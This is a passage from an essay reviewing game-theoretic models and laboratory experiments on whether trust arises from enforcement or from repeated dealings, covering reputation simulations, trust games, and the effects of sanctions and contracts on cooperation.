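If nobody has announced a cheat's offence, even his victim keeps dealing with him. If she refused, the others would think she was turning away an innocent man, and they might boycott her instead. His guilt therefore has to be common knowledge, not just known to many people, so that each person who refuses him can count on the others to understand why.

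Vanderschraaf doesn't claim that people will settle on the Humean strategy, since the folk theorem allows many other equilibria here too. People who follow the strategy also never forgive, so if everyone makes occasional mistakes, they all eventually boycott one another. False reports of guilt can have the same effect.

### Can gossip do the work?

Without public announcements, people can still tell each other about cheats. Vanderschraaf tested whether this is enough for reputation to work, starting from a computer model that Richard Gaylord and Louis D'Andria published in 1998. In that model, agents wander at random over a grid of 50 by 50 squares, 70 per cent of them occupied, and play the Covenant Game when two meet face to face. If both keep the agreement, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 2. If both cheat, each loses 1.

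In one simulation, half of the agents were Humeans, who kept their side of a deal unless the partner was on their blacklist. Partners who made a deal swapped blacklists. The other half were Fooles, who double-crossed everyone except those who had double-crossed them, but passed on only true information. Over 500 rounds, news of the Fooles spread quickly and the Humeans did far better.

Vanderschraaf then made the Fooles slightly cleverer. They double-crossed in only a third of their interactions, chosen at random, and put their victims' names on the blacklists they passed on. The Fooles now did better than the Humeans on average throughout the 500 rounds. The lie worked because Humeans who believed it refused to deal with the victim, so they never saw her blacklist, which had the Foole's name on it.

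In further runs of 1,000 rounds, the result depended on the proportions of Humeans and Fooles and on how often the Fooles cheated. When Humeans made up three quarters of the population, they eventually overtook Fooles who cheated a third of the time. When Fooles made up three quarters, the Humeans lost more and more. With equal numbers, Fooles who cheated three quarters of the time lost their lead by about round 600, because they behaved much like the original, easily detected Fooles. Even truthful Fooles who always cheated came out ahead when they made up 95 per cent of the population.

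Vanderschraaf concludes that private communication alone can't be relied on to deter cheats. His simulations support this for people who, like his Humeans, believe whatever they hear. A real miller would probably trust a stranger's accusation less than a friend's, and she might ask the accused for their side. Vanderschraaf says his experiments cover only a small part of the subject, since each agent follows one fixed rule and nobody joins or leaves. Gossip may work better among people who can judge its source, but they need to know whom to trust before they can use it.

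### How large can a trusting group become?

In *Trust Among Strangers*, Bicchieri, Duffy and Tolle simulated a trust game in which successful strategies spread, instead of giving each agent a fixed rule. Players switched at random between two roles. The first player could keep 1 point or hand it over, which tripled it. The second player could then return half or keep everything. The 16 strategies ranged from always trusting to never trusting, and from always repaying to keeping all the points until the first player stopped trusting.

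When each game lasted one round, players who neither trusted nor repaid took over. Trust usually began to dominate once games lasted two or three rounds, though it took ten if most players started out neither trusting nor repaying. In longer games that began with equal numbers of each strategy, about 60 per cent of the final population gave a partner a second chance after one betrayal, and 30 per cent never trusted again after the first betrayal. About 10 per cent trusted unconditionally, and they survived only because the other two groups had driven out the exploiters.

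In Bicchieri and colleagues' simulation, strategies respond to what the partner did earlier in the same game, so the players are strangers only at the start. When players meet just once, no trust remains. Bicchieri and colleagues present the simulation as an account of impersonal trust, but it supports Hume's argument about repeated dealings more than it explains how a miller could trust a carpenter she will never see again.

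Elsner and Schwardt (2012), in *Trust and Arena Size*, model how the number of potential partners affects cooperation. A relationship may end after any round, and people then draw new partners at random. In a group of n people, the chance of drawing the same partner again is about 1/n, so relationships last longer in small groups. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile there with a smaller share of cooperators.

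With the payoffs used here and a 50 per cent chance that a relationship continues, a group of five raises the effective δ to 0.6, and cooperation is worthwhile once half the others cooperate conditionally. The required share rises to 65 per cent in a group of 50 and 67 per cent in an unlimited population, so most of the benefit of small size is lost before a group reaches the size of a village.

Elsner and Schwardt then let cooperators remember past partners, pass on reports and turn away known defectors. Cooperators who make up a quarter of the population might then have half their dealings with one another, so cooperation can survive even if relationships would otherwise be too short to sustain it. But reports become less reliable as they pass through more people, which limits the share of cooperators the population can support. Elsner and Schwardt suggest that people who form the habit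 of cooperating in several such groups may come to trust strangers in general, though they argue for this informally and do not derive it from the model.

### A judge who cannot compel anyone

When a community grows too large for gossip to keep track of who cheats, its members can pay someone to keep a record. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled this in 1990, with merchants at a medieval fair and a judge who has no officers and cannot seize anyone's goods. Before a trade, a merchant can pay the judge to say whether his partner owes damages from an earlier case. If the partner then cheats him, he can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge may award damages. The partner can refuse to pay, but the judge records the debt. According to Vanderschraaf, a merchant who doesn't make restitution is in effect shut out of future trade at the fair.

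Suppose an inquiry costs 0.5 and δ is 0.8. A merchant with a clean record earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 a round. One with an unpaid debt gets only 2, because nobody deals honestly with him. A clean record is therefore worth 1.5 × 0.8/0.2, or 6 points, in future rounds, and a merchant will pay damages of up to 6 to keep it. Since cheating gains him only 1, any award between 1 and 6 gives him a reason to be honest. The award must also exceed the victim's cost of complaining, or she won't complain.

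The merchants have to keep paying for inquiries, but when everyone is honest, the judge always answers that the partner owes nothing, and each merchant would like to save the fee. If they all stopped asking, a debtor could trade as easily as anyone else. In the model, only a merchant who has made an inquiry may bring a complaint. His partner knows whether he has asked, and would cheat him if he hadn't. He therefore pays 0.5 to get 4 instead of 2.

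The judge must also be honest. He could clear a cheat for a bribe, or threaten to record a false debt against an honest merchant, who would pay up to 6 to prevent it. Suppose 20 merchants each pay for one inquiry a round. The judge earns 10 a round, and if his δ is also 0.8, his future fees are worth 40, far more than the 6 he could extort from one merchant. But if there were only a 10 per cent chance that the merchants would find out, his expected loss would be 4, and he would make the threat. Honest mistakes do less damage. Vanderschraaf cites work by Hill showing that cooperation in the model continues despite them if they are rare enough.

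### False names and new names

A record of conduct is useful only if it attributes the conduct to the right person. In *The Invisible Foole* (2009), Vanderschraaf gives Hobbes's Foole the ring from Plato's *Republic* that makes its wearer invisible. In this version, the ring also lets him look like someone else. He makes a covenant while disguised as another man, takes what he can and vanishes, and the community punishes the man he impersonated. A thief who uses a stolen credit card number does something similar.

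Vanderschraaf offers two replies to this Foole. The first is that the ring may fail one day. People might forgive an ordinary offender who has made amends, but never someone found to have used a ring. Suppose the Foole gets 2 a round by cheating instead of 1 by being honest, and nothing once he is exposed. If the chance of exposure is q in each round, honesty is at least as good for him when δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, δ must be at least 0.95.

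The second reply works even if the ring never fails. Each victim may lose patience and stop cooperating with anyone, so the Foole gradually destroys the cooperation he depends on. This is contagious punishment again, with the same weakness: in a large population, one thief's victims take a long time to affect everyone else. Vanderschraaf considers both replies inconclusive because the Foole has no particular reason to expect people to be so unforgiving.

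A cheat can also escape his record by starting again under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001, with online traders in mind. If a community treats every newcomer as innocent, a cheat can defect, change his name and defect again. So the community has to distrust all newcomers, because it can't tell honest ones from returning cheats.

For example, established traders could defect against each newcomer in his first round and accept him afterwards if he cooperates anyway. With the payoffs used here, an established trader who cheats and then changes his name gains 1 but gets 0 instead of 4 in the next round, which deters him if δ is at least 1/4. A newcomer must also prefer getting 0 once and 4 in every later round to getting 2 in every round by changing his name each time, which requires a δ of at least 1/2. Friedman and Resnick found that no other arrangement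 could produce substantially more cooperation as long as traders could change names freely.

An entry fee would have a similar effect. If δ is 0.8, a fee of 1.25 cancels the 1-point gain from cheating and rejoining, but it also keeps out honest people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick's other remedy was to give each person one permanent name, which lets honest newcomers in without a penalty. Someone then has to issue the names and make sure nobody gets two. Software agents raise the same identity problem because they are easy to copy and rename.

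### Who keeps the record?

Hobbes denied that people in the state of nature have letters or any other means of spreading knowledge widely. Vanderschraaf points out that Hobbes can therefore reconcile his reply to the Foole with his case for a state. The reply holds only where people can find out who has cheated, and they may need a civil society for that. But the institution they need might only have to publish information, without punishing anyone.

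People must still trust such an institution, just as Hobbes's subjects must trust the magistrate. Vanderschraaf says that traders who defer to a judge and pay to support him have taken steps much like those that create a Leviathan, though the threat of shunning takes the place of force.

The two accounts therefore disagree less about large communities than about a pair of neighbours. Repeated dealings can sustain honest trade among strangers if someone keeps a reliable record, and the record-keeper has a reason to be reliable because he wants next year's fees. How far he differs from Hobbes's sovereign depends on whether people can leave. Merchants who distrust him can take their business to another fair. But if they can make a living at only one fair, he can ruin them by recording a false debt, even though he has no officers to enforce it.

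## Which comes first in experiments with people?

In the models described so far, selfish people keep their agreements because of courts, record-keepers or future trades. In 1995, the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published an experiment that removed all three, to see whether anyone would still trust a stranger.

### Trusting a stranger once

According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg and colleagues gave $10 to each member of 32 pairs of students at the University of Minnesota. The first player could send any part of her $10 to the second, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. The second player then decided how much to return. Each pair played once, and all choices were completely anonymous.

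Thirty of the 32 first players sent something, although a first player who expected a selfish partner to keep everything would have sent nothing. They sent $5.16 on average, and five sent the full $10. The second players varied more. Of the 28 whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, while about four in ten returned more than their partners had sent. Because the money tripled, a first player broke even if she got back a third of what her partner had received. The second players returned about 30 per cent on average, so trusting them cost the first players about 50 cents each.

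If people care only about their own money, neither account can explain these results. The second players faced no punishment for keeping the money and had no future trades to protect, yet many repaid a stranger who had relied on them. Still, Hobbes could point to the 12 who kept nearly everything. Someone trusting a stranger with her life instead of five dollars would have good reason to worry about meeting one of them.

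Berg and colleagues also tested whether people would trust more after seeing how others had played, by showing 28 new pairs a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done. First players sent $5.36 on average, an increase too small to be statistically significant. Second players returned $6.46 on average, which gave first players a profit of $1.10, though the rise in repayments was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The summary may therefore have affected repayment more than trust. *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, which repeats and extends this test, reports weaker and more mixed results than the original.

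### Trust, generosity or a taste for risk?

*Reciprocal Motives* notes that first players might also send money out of generosity, without expecting any of it back. To separate generosity from trust, the economist James Cox compared the trust game with two others. In one, the second player couldn't return anything, so whatever the first player sent was a gift. In the other, the second player received money that the first player hadn't chosen to send.

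Cox found that people sent less when the receiver could not return anything, which suggests that senders in the ordinary game are partly generous and partly trusting. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated his design online with participants in the United States and found the same. But they could not reproduce his second result, that people return more to someone who chose to trust them. Receivers returned about as much when the money reached them automatically. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, had also replicated the senders' trust with online workers, but not the receivers' reciprocity.

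These replications count against Pettit's idea that relying on people gives them a reason to prove reliable. The receivers seem to have shared because they were willing to share with anyone. Pettit could reply that anonymous players don't have to worry about losing anyone's good opinion.

Sending money may also reflect a willingness to take risks. A 2004 review of *Trust and Reciprocity*, a collection edited by Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, cites two experiments suggesting that the trust game measures attitudes to risk as much as trust. But Ashraf et al. (2006) observe in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that trusting earns people roughly nothing on average, so those who saw it only as an investment would keep making bad investments. Sending money is a poor gamble because keeping it gives about the same average return without the risk.

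Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications of the experiment with more than 23,000 participants. First players sent less when their partner was simulated. That fits the generosity explanation, since few people want to be generous to a computer program, but first players may also have expected a program to return less. Johnson and Mislin found no significant difference between experiments that hid participants' choices from the experimenters and those that didn't, so first players were probably not sending money just to impress the people running the study.

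### Does the prospect of further rounds produce cooperation?

Experimenters can test the repeated-interaction account directly by setting the continuation probability, δ. After each round, a computer draws a random number to decide whether the pair will play another. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared these games with games of a fixed length. People cooperated more when the end was uncertain, even though both kinds of game lasted equally long on average. They also cooperated four times as often when δ was 0.75 as they did in single-round games.

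Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim made a similar comparison with trust games. As players gained experience, trust held up better in games with an uncertain end than in games with a known last round. But people in experiments rarely behave as backward induction predicts. According to the review of *Trust and Reciprocity*, Ostrom found that cooperation usually declines slowly over repeated rounds and that participants don't seem to reason back from the last round.

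Another experiment shows when people use the opportunity to cooperate that repetition gives them. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with a randomly chosen partner for each one. A player got 50 points for defecting against a cooperator, 25 if both defected, and 12 for cooperating against a defector. If both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session.

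We can work out the trust threshold for each version if we assume that each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. In the version where mutual cooperation earns 40 points and δ is 3/4, a game lasts four rounds on average. Against a conditional cooperator, cooperating earns 4 × 40 = 160 points and defecting earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125, so cooperating gains 35. Against a constant defector, cooperating loses 25 − 12 = 13. The threshold is therefore 13/(13 + 35), or 27 per cent.

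| Continuation probability δ | 32 points for mutual cooperation | 40 points | 48 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | No confidence is enough | 72% | 38% |
| 3/4 | 81% | 27% | 16% |

Where no level of confidence was enough to make cooperating worthwhile, cooperation fell to low levels as the students gained experience. Where the threshold was 72 or 81 per cent, cooperation was an equilibrium but did not necessarily become more common. Where the threshold was below 50 per cent, cooperation increased on average, though it fell in several sessions. It reached a high level only when both δ and the reward for mutual cooperation were high enough.

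The prospect of further rounds therefore makes cooperation possible, but people also need enough confidence in their partners to attempt it. An experiment by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, suggests that this confidence matters. Among other things, they varied what a player gets for cooperating with someone who defects. This payoff has no effect on whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but it determines how much a player loses by trusting someone who defects. With the payoffs used earlier and a δ of 0.8, lowering it from 0 to −4 would raise the trust threshold from 22 to 46 per cent. Blonski and colleagues found that changing this payoff affected how much people cooperated.

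Ahn, Ostrom, Schmidt and Walker, whose work appears in *Trust and Reciprocity*, varied both the temptation to exploit a cooperator and the loss from being exploited. In a single game, about 30 per cent of people cooperated, and these changes made no significant difference. In repeated games, people cooperated less when the temptation or the loss was larger. The *Trust and Reciprocity* review suggests that differences in temptation and loss matter only when players can judge their partners by their past behaviour.

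People take time to learn how much cooperation to expect. In a survey of the field, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) combined data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with payoffs similar to those used here.

| Repeated games played, including this one | Cooperation when δ is 0.105 | Cooperation when δ is 0.895 |
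|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 81% |

At first, δ makes little difference. Nearly half of the people cooperate when δ is 0.105, although cooperation with these payoffs needs a δ of at least 1/3. More than a third defect when δ is 0.895, although cooperating would be the better choice if they were only about 6 per cent confident that their partner would cooperate. By the fifteenth game, their choices fit the incentives much more closely. This change supports the repeated-interaction account's claim that people adjust to the results of their dealings, but it doesn't explain their first choices.

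Keeping the same partner also matters. Duffy and Ochs, whose results Dal Bó and Fréchette summarise, compared people who kept the same partner throughout a repeated game with people who changed partners between rounds. Both groups had a high chance of playing another round. Cooperation rose with experience among people who kept the same partner, but not among those who changed partners.

### When does a good record build trust?

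Other experiments measure how trust changes as people deal with each other. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game* combines 68 studies in which more than 8,000 people each played several rounds with the same partner. How often the partner repaid them had by far the largest influence on how much they learned to trust. Since experimenters often controlled how trustworthy the partner was, this is good evidence that the partner's conduct caused the trust. Telling people beforehand how trustworthy a partner was could also affect how much they learned.

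But some histories of cooperation build more trust than others. In 1994, the sociologist Peter Kollock published an experiment inspired by the markets for rice and raw rubber. A buyer can check the quality of rice on the spot, but may not learn the quality of rubber until after processing it. In Kollock's laboratory market, some buyers knew the quality of the goods before they paid, while others found out afterwards and could be cheated. When quality was uncertain, participants stuck more to the same partners and came to trust them more.

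Linda Molm, Nobuyuki Takahashi and Gretchen Peterson compared two forms of exchange in an experiment they published in 2000. In negotiated exchange, participants agreed on binding terms. In reciprocal exchange, each participant gave something to a partner without knowing whether they would get anything back. People trusted their partners more after reciprocal exchange, although it gave them less protection.

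In both experiments, trust grew more where a partner could have behaved badly and didn't. If the miller can inspect every joint of the cart before handing over any flour, she learns little about the carpenter's honesty from an honest delivery. In Kreps and colleagues' model, she also couldn't tell from the carpenter's deliveries whether he was sincere.

Kollock and Molm's group measured how much people trusted each other by the end of the experiments, so their results fit the view that trust results from cooperation. But people also choose to keep dealing with partners they already trust. Comparing two kinds of market can show that uncertainty affects trust, but not whether trust or loyalty came first in a particular pair. Uncertainty can also produce distrust, because it gives dishonest partners a chance to cheat.

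### Does trust predict cooperation?

Many psychologists have asked people what they expect a partner to do, then compared those expectations with the choices the same people made. The meta-analysis *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) covers 147 such results and 65 that compared cooperation with trust in people generally. Most came from prisoner's dilemmas and games in which people contribute to a common fund. The correlation between expecting others to cooperate and cooperating oneself was 0.58, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between cooperation and trust in people generally was only 0.26. What people expect from their partner in a particular game is therefore a much better predictor of their cooperation than their trust in people generally.

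Balliet and Van Lange also found that trust was more strongly related to cooperation when people's interests conflicted more. For prisoner's dilemmas, they measured conflict with an index that divides the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. A lower value means more conflict. In the game used earlier, the index is (4 − 2)/(5 − 0), or 0.4. The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.65 in games with an index of 0.33 and 0.45 in games with an index of 0.50. The pattern remained when they accounted for other differences between the studies. Expectations also predicted behaviour better between individuals (a correlation of 0.60) than between groups (0.43).

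The correlation between expectations and cooperation was just as strong in single prisoner's dilemmas as in repeated ones. This is surprising if people care only about their own points, because their expectations should then make no difference in a single game. Many people evidently want to cooperate if the other player does, and they defect mainly to avoid being exploited. For them, a game whose money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma is closer to an assurance game, in which the best choice can depend on whether they trust the other player.

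The correlation could also arise because people's decisions shape their expectations. Someone who has decided to cooperate may assume that other people are like her, and someone who has decided to defect may justify it by expecting others to defect. Balliet and Van Lange found similar correlations in studies that asked about expectations before the choice (0.58) and after it (0.55). But asking first doesn't settle the matter, because people may already have made up their minds.

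Some experiments also measure trust by behaviour. In 1984, Orbell and colleagues let people decide whether to enter a prisoner's dilemma before choosing whether to cooperate in it. The *Trust and Reciprocity* review treats entering as an act of trust that researchers can compare with cooperation. This keeps the two separate, but someone may also enter because she hopes to exploit her partner.

### Changing trust while keeping everything else the same

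To find out whether trust causes cooperation, experimenters need to change trust and nothing else. *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 629 people, mainly students in Zurich. Each market had seven employers and ten workers, and usually ran for 15 rounds. Employers offered wages and asked for a level of effort, but workers who accepted could choose any level. More effort benefited the employer but cost the worker something.

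Before trading began, Bartling and colleagues showed the employers results from an earlier experiment. Some employers saw a session in which workers responded to high wages with high effort, while others saw one in which workers did little whatever they earned. The workers saw neither. Employers who had seen the high-effort session predicted significantly more effort than the others did, so the two groups began with different levels of trust.

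The effect of this difference depended on the rules of the market. In the first version, employers didn't have to pay the wages they promised, and everyone received a new identification number each round, so nobody could recognise a former partner. Employers who had seen the encouraging example came to promise more than 50 points but pay fewer than 10. Workers soon stopped responding to these promises, and the gains from trade were about the same whether employers had started with high or low trust.

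In the second version, employers had to pay what they offered, but partners still couldn't recognise each other. Trusting employers offered higher wages, and workers put in more effort on average. But some workers took the money and did very little, so high wages weren't profitable. As employers learned this, they reduced their offers, and most of the benefit of initial trust disappeared.

In the third version, wages were binding and people kept the same identification numbers. Employers received an imperfect signal of each worker's effort and could choose whom to rehire. Trusting employers offered good wages, learned which workers responded, and made later offers to them. Employers who started with low trust offered low wages and never learned which workers would have responded to better ones. The difference in cooperation was large until it narrowed shortly before the end.

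This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that trust can cause cooperation. It also supports Gambetta's argument that distrust can keep people from finding out they were wrong. But trust had a lasting effect only when employers could make credible offers and respond to what each worker had done. Where they couldn't, the effect of their initial optimism faded with experience. Repeated dealings alone weren't enough either, since the distrustful employers in the third version had the same opportunities and made much less use of them.

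### What people bring to a first encounter

The workers in Zurich had seen no example, so their predictions show what people expected without one. On average, they were about as optimistic as the employers who had seen trustworthy workers. Bartling and colleagues had made the distrustful employers more pessimistic than usual.

Experimenters can record the order in which trust and cooperation change during such an experiment, but that order doesn't tell them how participants acquired the optimism they arrived with. The participants had spent their lives among courts, contracts and police. They had also dealt with strangers before, and had made many agreements that people kept without any official stepping in. The laboratory is itself a protected place, where experimenters pay what they promised and no participant can take another's money by force.

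Experiments with children address that question more directly. The *Trust and Reciprocity* review describes a chapter by William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and colleagues, who had American schoolchildren in grades 3, 6, 9 and 12 play a trust game with anonymous children from each grade. The children trusted less than adults generally do, but trust differed little between grades. The researchers concluded that most of the relevant learning must happen either very early or after children leave school. Adults have had more dealings with other people and more experience of the law, so the comparison with children doesn't show which of the two made adults more trusting.

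## Do sanctions and contracts build trust or displace it?

If Hobbes was right, a miller who distrusts carpenters should be willing to deal with them once a magistrate punishes those who cheat. Experimenters can test this by adding a penalty for cheating to a game, but they have to separate a player's trust in the institution from her trust in her partner. Only trust in her partner gives her a reason to cooperate after the penalty is removed.

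Hobbes's account requires people to trust only the institution, so he would have expected cooperation to fall when a sanction ends. Results would count against the enforcement account only if people who had lived under a sanction ended up trusting each other less than people who never had one.

### Who pays for an enforcer?

In the 1980s, Toshio Yamagishi ran experiments in which members of four-person groups decided how much money to give up for the benefit of the others. In some conditions, they could also pay into a fund for fining whoever had given least. Yamagishi used a questionnaire to measure how much each person trusted people in general. Van Lange and colleagues (2013), who review this work, report that people paid for sanctions if they wanted the group to cooperate but didn't trust the others to do so voluntarily.

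This is close to the order Hobbes described, in which distrust leads people to set up an enforcer and the enforcer makes them cooperate. But everyone gains from the fine, and each member would rather let someone else pay for it. Paying is therefore a form of cooperation, and an enforcer of this kind depends on people who cooperate before it exists. In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran ran an experiment in which people had to build a sanction scheme by voluntary effort. Participants kept their effort high when it cost little compared with the benefits.

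In 1988, Yamagishi published a replication with 48 American groups. The main findings held. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese participants in the original experiment, and they cooperated more when there was no sanction. Yamagishi had also predicted that the two nationalities would pay different amounts for sanctions, but they didn't, even though distrust helped to explain which individuals paid.

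### Punishment by fellow players

In experiments published in 2000 and 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players punish each other directly, without a fund. Balliet and Van Lange (2013) describe the usual version in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*. Each of four players gets 10 units and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and divide equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 15. But a player who keeps her 10 while the others contribute all of theirs ends up with 21.25, and the others get 11.25 each. The players then see who gave what, and any of them can pay 1 unit to take 3 from another.

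If all three contributors pay 1 unit to punish the free rider, she loses 9, more than the 6.25 she gained, so the penalty is large enough by Hobbes's rule. But each contributor would do better to let the others punish her, and a selfish player who will never meet the free rider again would pay nothing.

In the 2002 experiment, 236 people in Switzerland changed groups after every round, and many still paid to punish others. Balliet and Van Lange calculate that the option to punish raised contributions by 1.35 standard deviations, a large effect. Sanctions and repeated dealings seem to strengthen each other. Across many such experiments, punishment worked better when people stayed in the same group and when they played more rounds. In one British comparison, it raised contributions by 0.71 standard deviations in games of 10 rounds and by 1.95 in games of 50.

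Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach asked in 2006 whether people would choose to join a community with sanctions. They put 84 people in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. Each round, people joined either a community where members could pay to reward or punish each other, or one where they couldn't. Only 37 per cent chose the community with sanctions in the first round, but 93 per cent did in the last. By then its members were contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community.

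Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five laboratories, the results met all the team's criteria for a successful replication, and between 81 and 97 per cent of participants ended up under sanctions. In Oxford only 64 per cent did, and in Oxford and Warsaw the participants under sanctions did not earn significantly more than those without them. The early reluctance did not replicate either, since more than half of the participants in every laboratory chose sanctions from the start.

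Sanctions lowered earnings at first. In the opening round of the replications, people in the sanctioning community earned 33 to 36 tokens on average, while those outside it earned about 44. The sanctioning community earned more only later, when its members were contributing more.

The experimenters listed the players in a new random order each round, so nobody could learn to trust a particular partner. People who joined the community with sanctions were relying on the system, or on its members as a group. Lo Iacono and colleagues, like Fehr and Gächter, measured how much people contributed. We can't infer from that whether people thought the others would have contributed without the threat of sanctions.

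### What the miller learns from a forced delivery

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied trust in the partner more directly in experiments published in 2002. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* explains their idea with two competing companies that agree not to use a cheap but polluting process. If they have only each other's word and both keep it, their chief executives come to trust each other. If they have signed a formal contract, each assumes that the other complies only because of the contract. In the experiments, people who had dealt with a partner under a binding contract trusted that partner less after losing the contract than people whose contract had never been binding did.

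Suppose the miller thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the carpenter is honest and always delivers, and a 50 per cent chance that he is an opportunist who delivers only 40 per cent of the time when nobody can punish him. After five deliveries in a town with no magistrate, she can be 99 per cent sure that the carpenter is honest, because an opportunist would almost certainly have cheated by then. If fear of a magistrate makes opportunists deliver 90 per cent of the time, the same five deliveries make her only 63 per cent sure, and if it makes them deliver every time, she stays at 50 per cent.

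The miller has to take a risk to learn this. Without the magistrate, she has a 30 per cent chance of losing her flour in the first trade. The sanction protects her from that risk but also keeps her from learning what the carpenter is like, much as binding terms did in Molm's comparison of negotiated and reciprocal exchange.

On this reasoning, a sanction stops trust in the partner from growing but doesn't reduce it. In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) suggest that a sanction may also lead people to think that others act only out of self-interest. If the town posts a magistrate beside the mill, the miller may infer that many carpenters cheat and lower her estimate of their trustworthiness before anyone has delivered anything.

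In experiments by Mulder and colleagues, people who had experienced a sanction later trusted their group members less than people who had not. Where trust had been high at the start, the sanction also reduced cooperation. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) found in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* that having a sanction made people more pessimistic about what the group could achieve, and that support for keeping it was strong whatever feedback they got. A sanction may therefore create a need for itself, because people who have had one no longer think they can manage without it.

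It is less clear whether people also cooperate less after a sanction ends. Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) ran two experiments in which groups used both rewards and punishments, and cooperation fell significantly when these ended. A moral appeal produced as much cooperation as the sanctions did, and that cooperation lasted better. Trust in other group members statistically accounted for at least part of the difference.

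Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) tested punishment alone on 200 people in Japan who played in fixed groups of four. They registered their prediction in advance. Each player had 20 points a round, and in half of the groups anyone who gave less than 10 was fined 12 points. Each point given returned half a point to the giver, so a player who gave 10 lost only 5 points and avoided the fine.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Groups that began with a fine | Groups that never had one |
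|---|---|---|
| First five rounds | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| Last five rounds, with no fine for anyone | 7.7 | 5.7 |

Contributions almost halved when the fine ended, but they remained slightly higher than in the groups that had never had one. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the prediction. Mizuno and Shimizu had enough participants to detect only a large effect, and they suggest that contributions in the comparison groups may have been too low for the previously fined groups to fall clearly below them. They also report that earlier experiments consistently found a loss of trust but often no significant loss of cooperation. Sanctions therefore seem to displace some trust in the partner, but the evidence that people then cooperate less is weak.

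### When enforcement makes partners less trustworthy

A threat may also change how the threatened person behaves. In a 2003 paper, Fehr and Rockenbach reported a trust game in which the first player, the investor, said how much she wanted back. In one version, she could also threaten a fixed fine of 4 units if the second player returned less than she had asked for. Second players returned the smallest share when the investor threatened the fine and the largest when she could have threatened it but chose not to.

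The fine was too small to enforce most requests. If an investor sent 10 units, which the experimenters tripled, and asked for 15 back, a selfish partner would keep all 30 and pay the fine of 4. The threat made people less willing to repay, but didn't frighten them enough to make them do it anyway. Partners repaid generously when investors chose not to threaten a fine, which supports Pettit's view that openly relying on people can make them more reliable. But investors chose whether to threaten, so those who did may also have made greedier requests.

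Van Lange and colleagues cite several studies in which sanctions, especially small ones, reduced cooperation. A sanction may weaken people's own wish to cooperate, or lead them to see an ethical decision as a business one. Kuwabara, in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, describes a growing body of research on enforcement devices that backfire. These effects concern trustworthiness. If the carpenter stops caring about treating the miller fairly and begins to weigh the cart against the fine, she has good reason to trust him less.

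A threat to punish also requires resources. *Carry a big stick* points out that when punishing costs money, a rich investor can do more damage than a poor one. A miller who has little left after handing over her flour can't frighten a wealthy carpenter by threatening to spend what remains on punishing him.

Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck argued in 2001 that moderate enforcement can be worse than very little or a great deal. Kreps's trust game shows how this could happen. Suppose a court catches a cheating carpenter with probability e, makes him deliver the cart and fines him 5 points. An honest carpenter gets 10 points and a cheat averages 15 − 10e. The miller gets 10 from an honest carpenter and averages 15e − 5 from a cheat.

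| Chance that the court catches a cheat | Average payoff to a cheat (honesty brings 10) | The miller's average payoff from a cheat | Confidence she needs in the carpenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | −2 | Above 17% |
| 40% | 11 | 1 | None |
| 60% | 9 | 4 | None |

When the court catches 60 per cent of cheats, the carpenter does better by being honest. When it catches only 20 per cent, he is tempted to cheat, but the miller loses by dealing with a cheat, so she has to choose carefully. If she can tell something about carpenters' characters, the honest ones get more of her trade. At 40 per cent, she can afford to deal with anyone because the court covers enough of her losses. Cheats still earn more than honest carpenters and no longer lose customers, so cheating can spread.

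Bohnet and colleagues found support for this pattern in a laboratory experiment. Their result suggests that an enforcer whose powers grow gradually may make people careless about whom they trust before it can deter the untrustworthy.

### Promises, and sanctions that people choose

If a binding contract can displace trust in the partner, people might do better with an agreement that nobody can enforce, although Hobbes thought words were too weak for this. *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?* (2006) describes an experiment on single deals between strangers. People traded more when no contract was binding than when contracts were binding for some players, although standard theory predicted no trade in the first case and full trade in the second. In another trust experiment, *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007), people trusted more and were more trustworthy when they could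 use words, especially if they reached an agreement in words and didn't just exchange numerical proposals.

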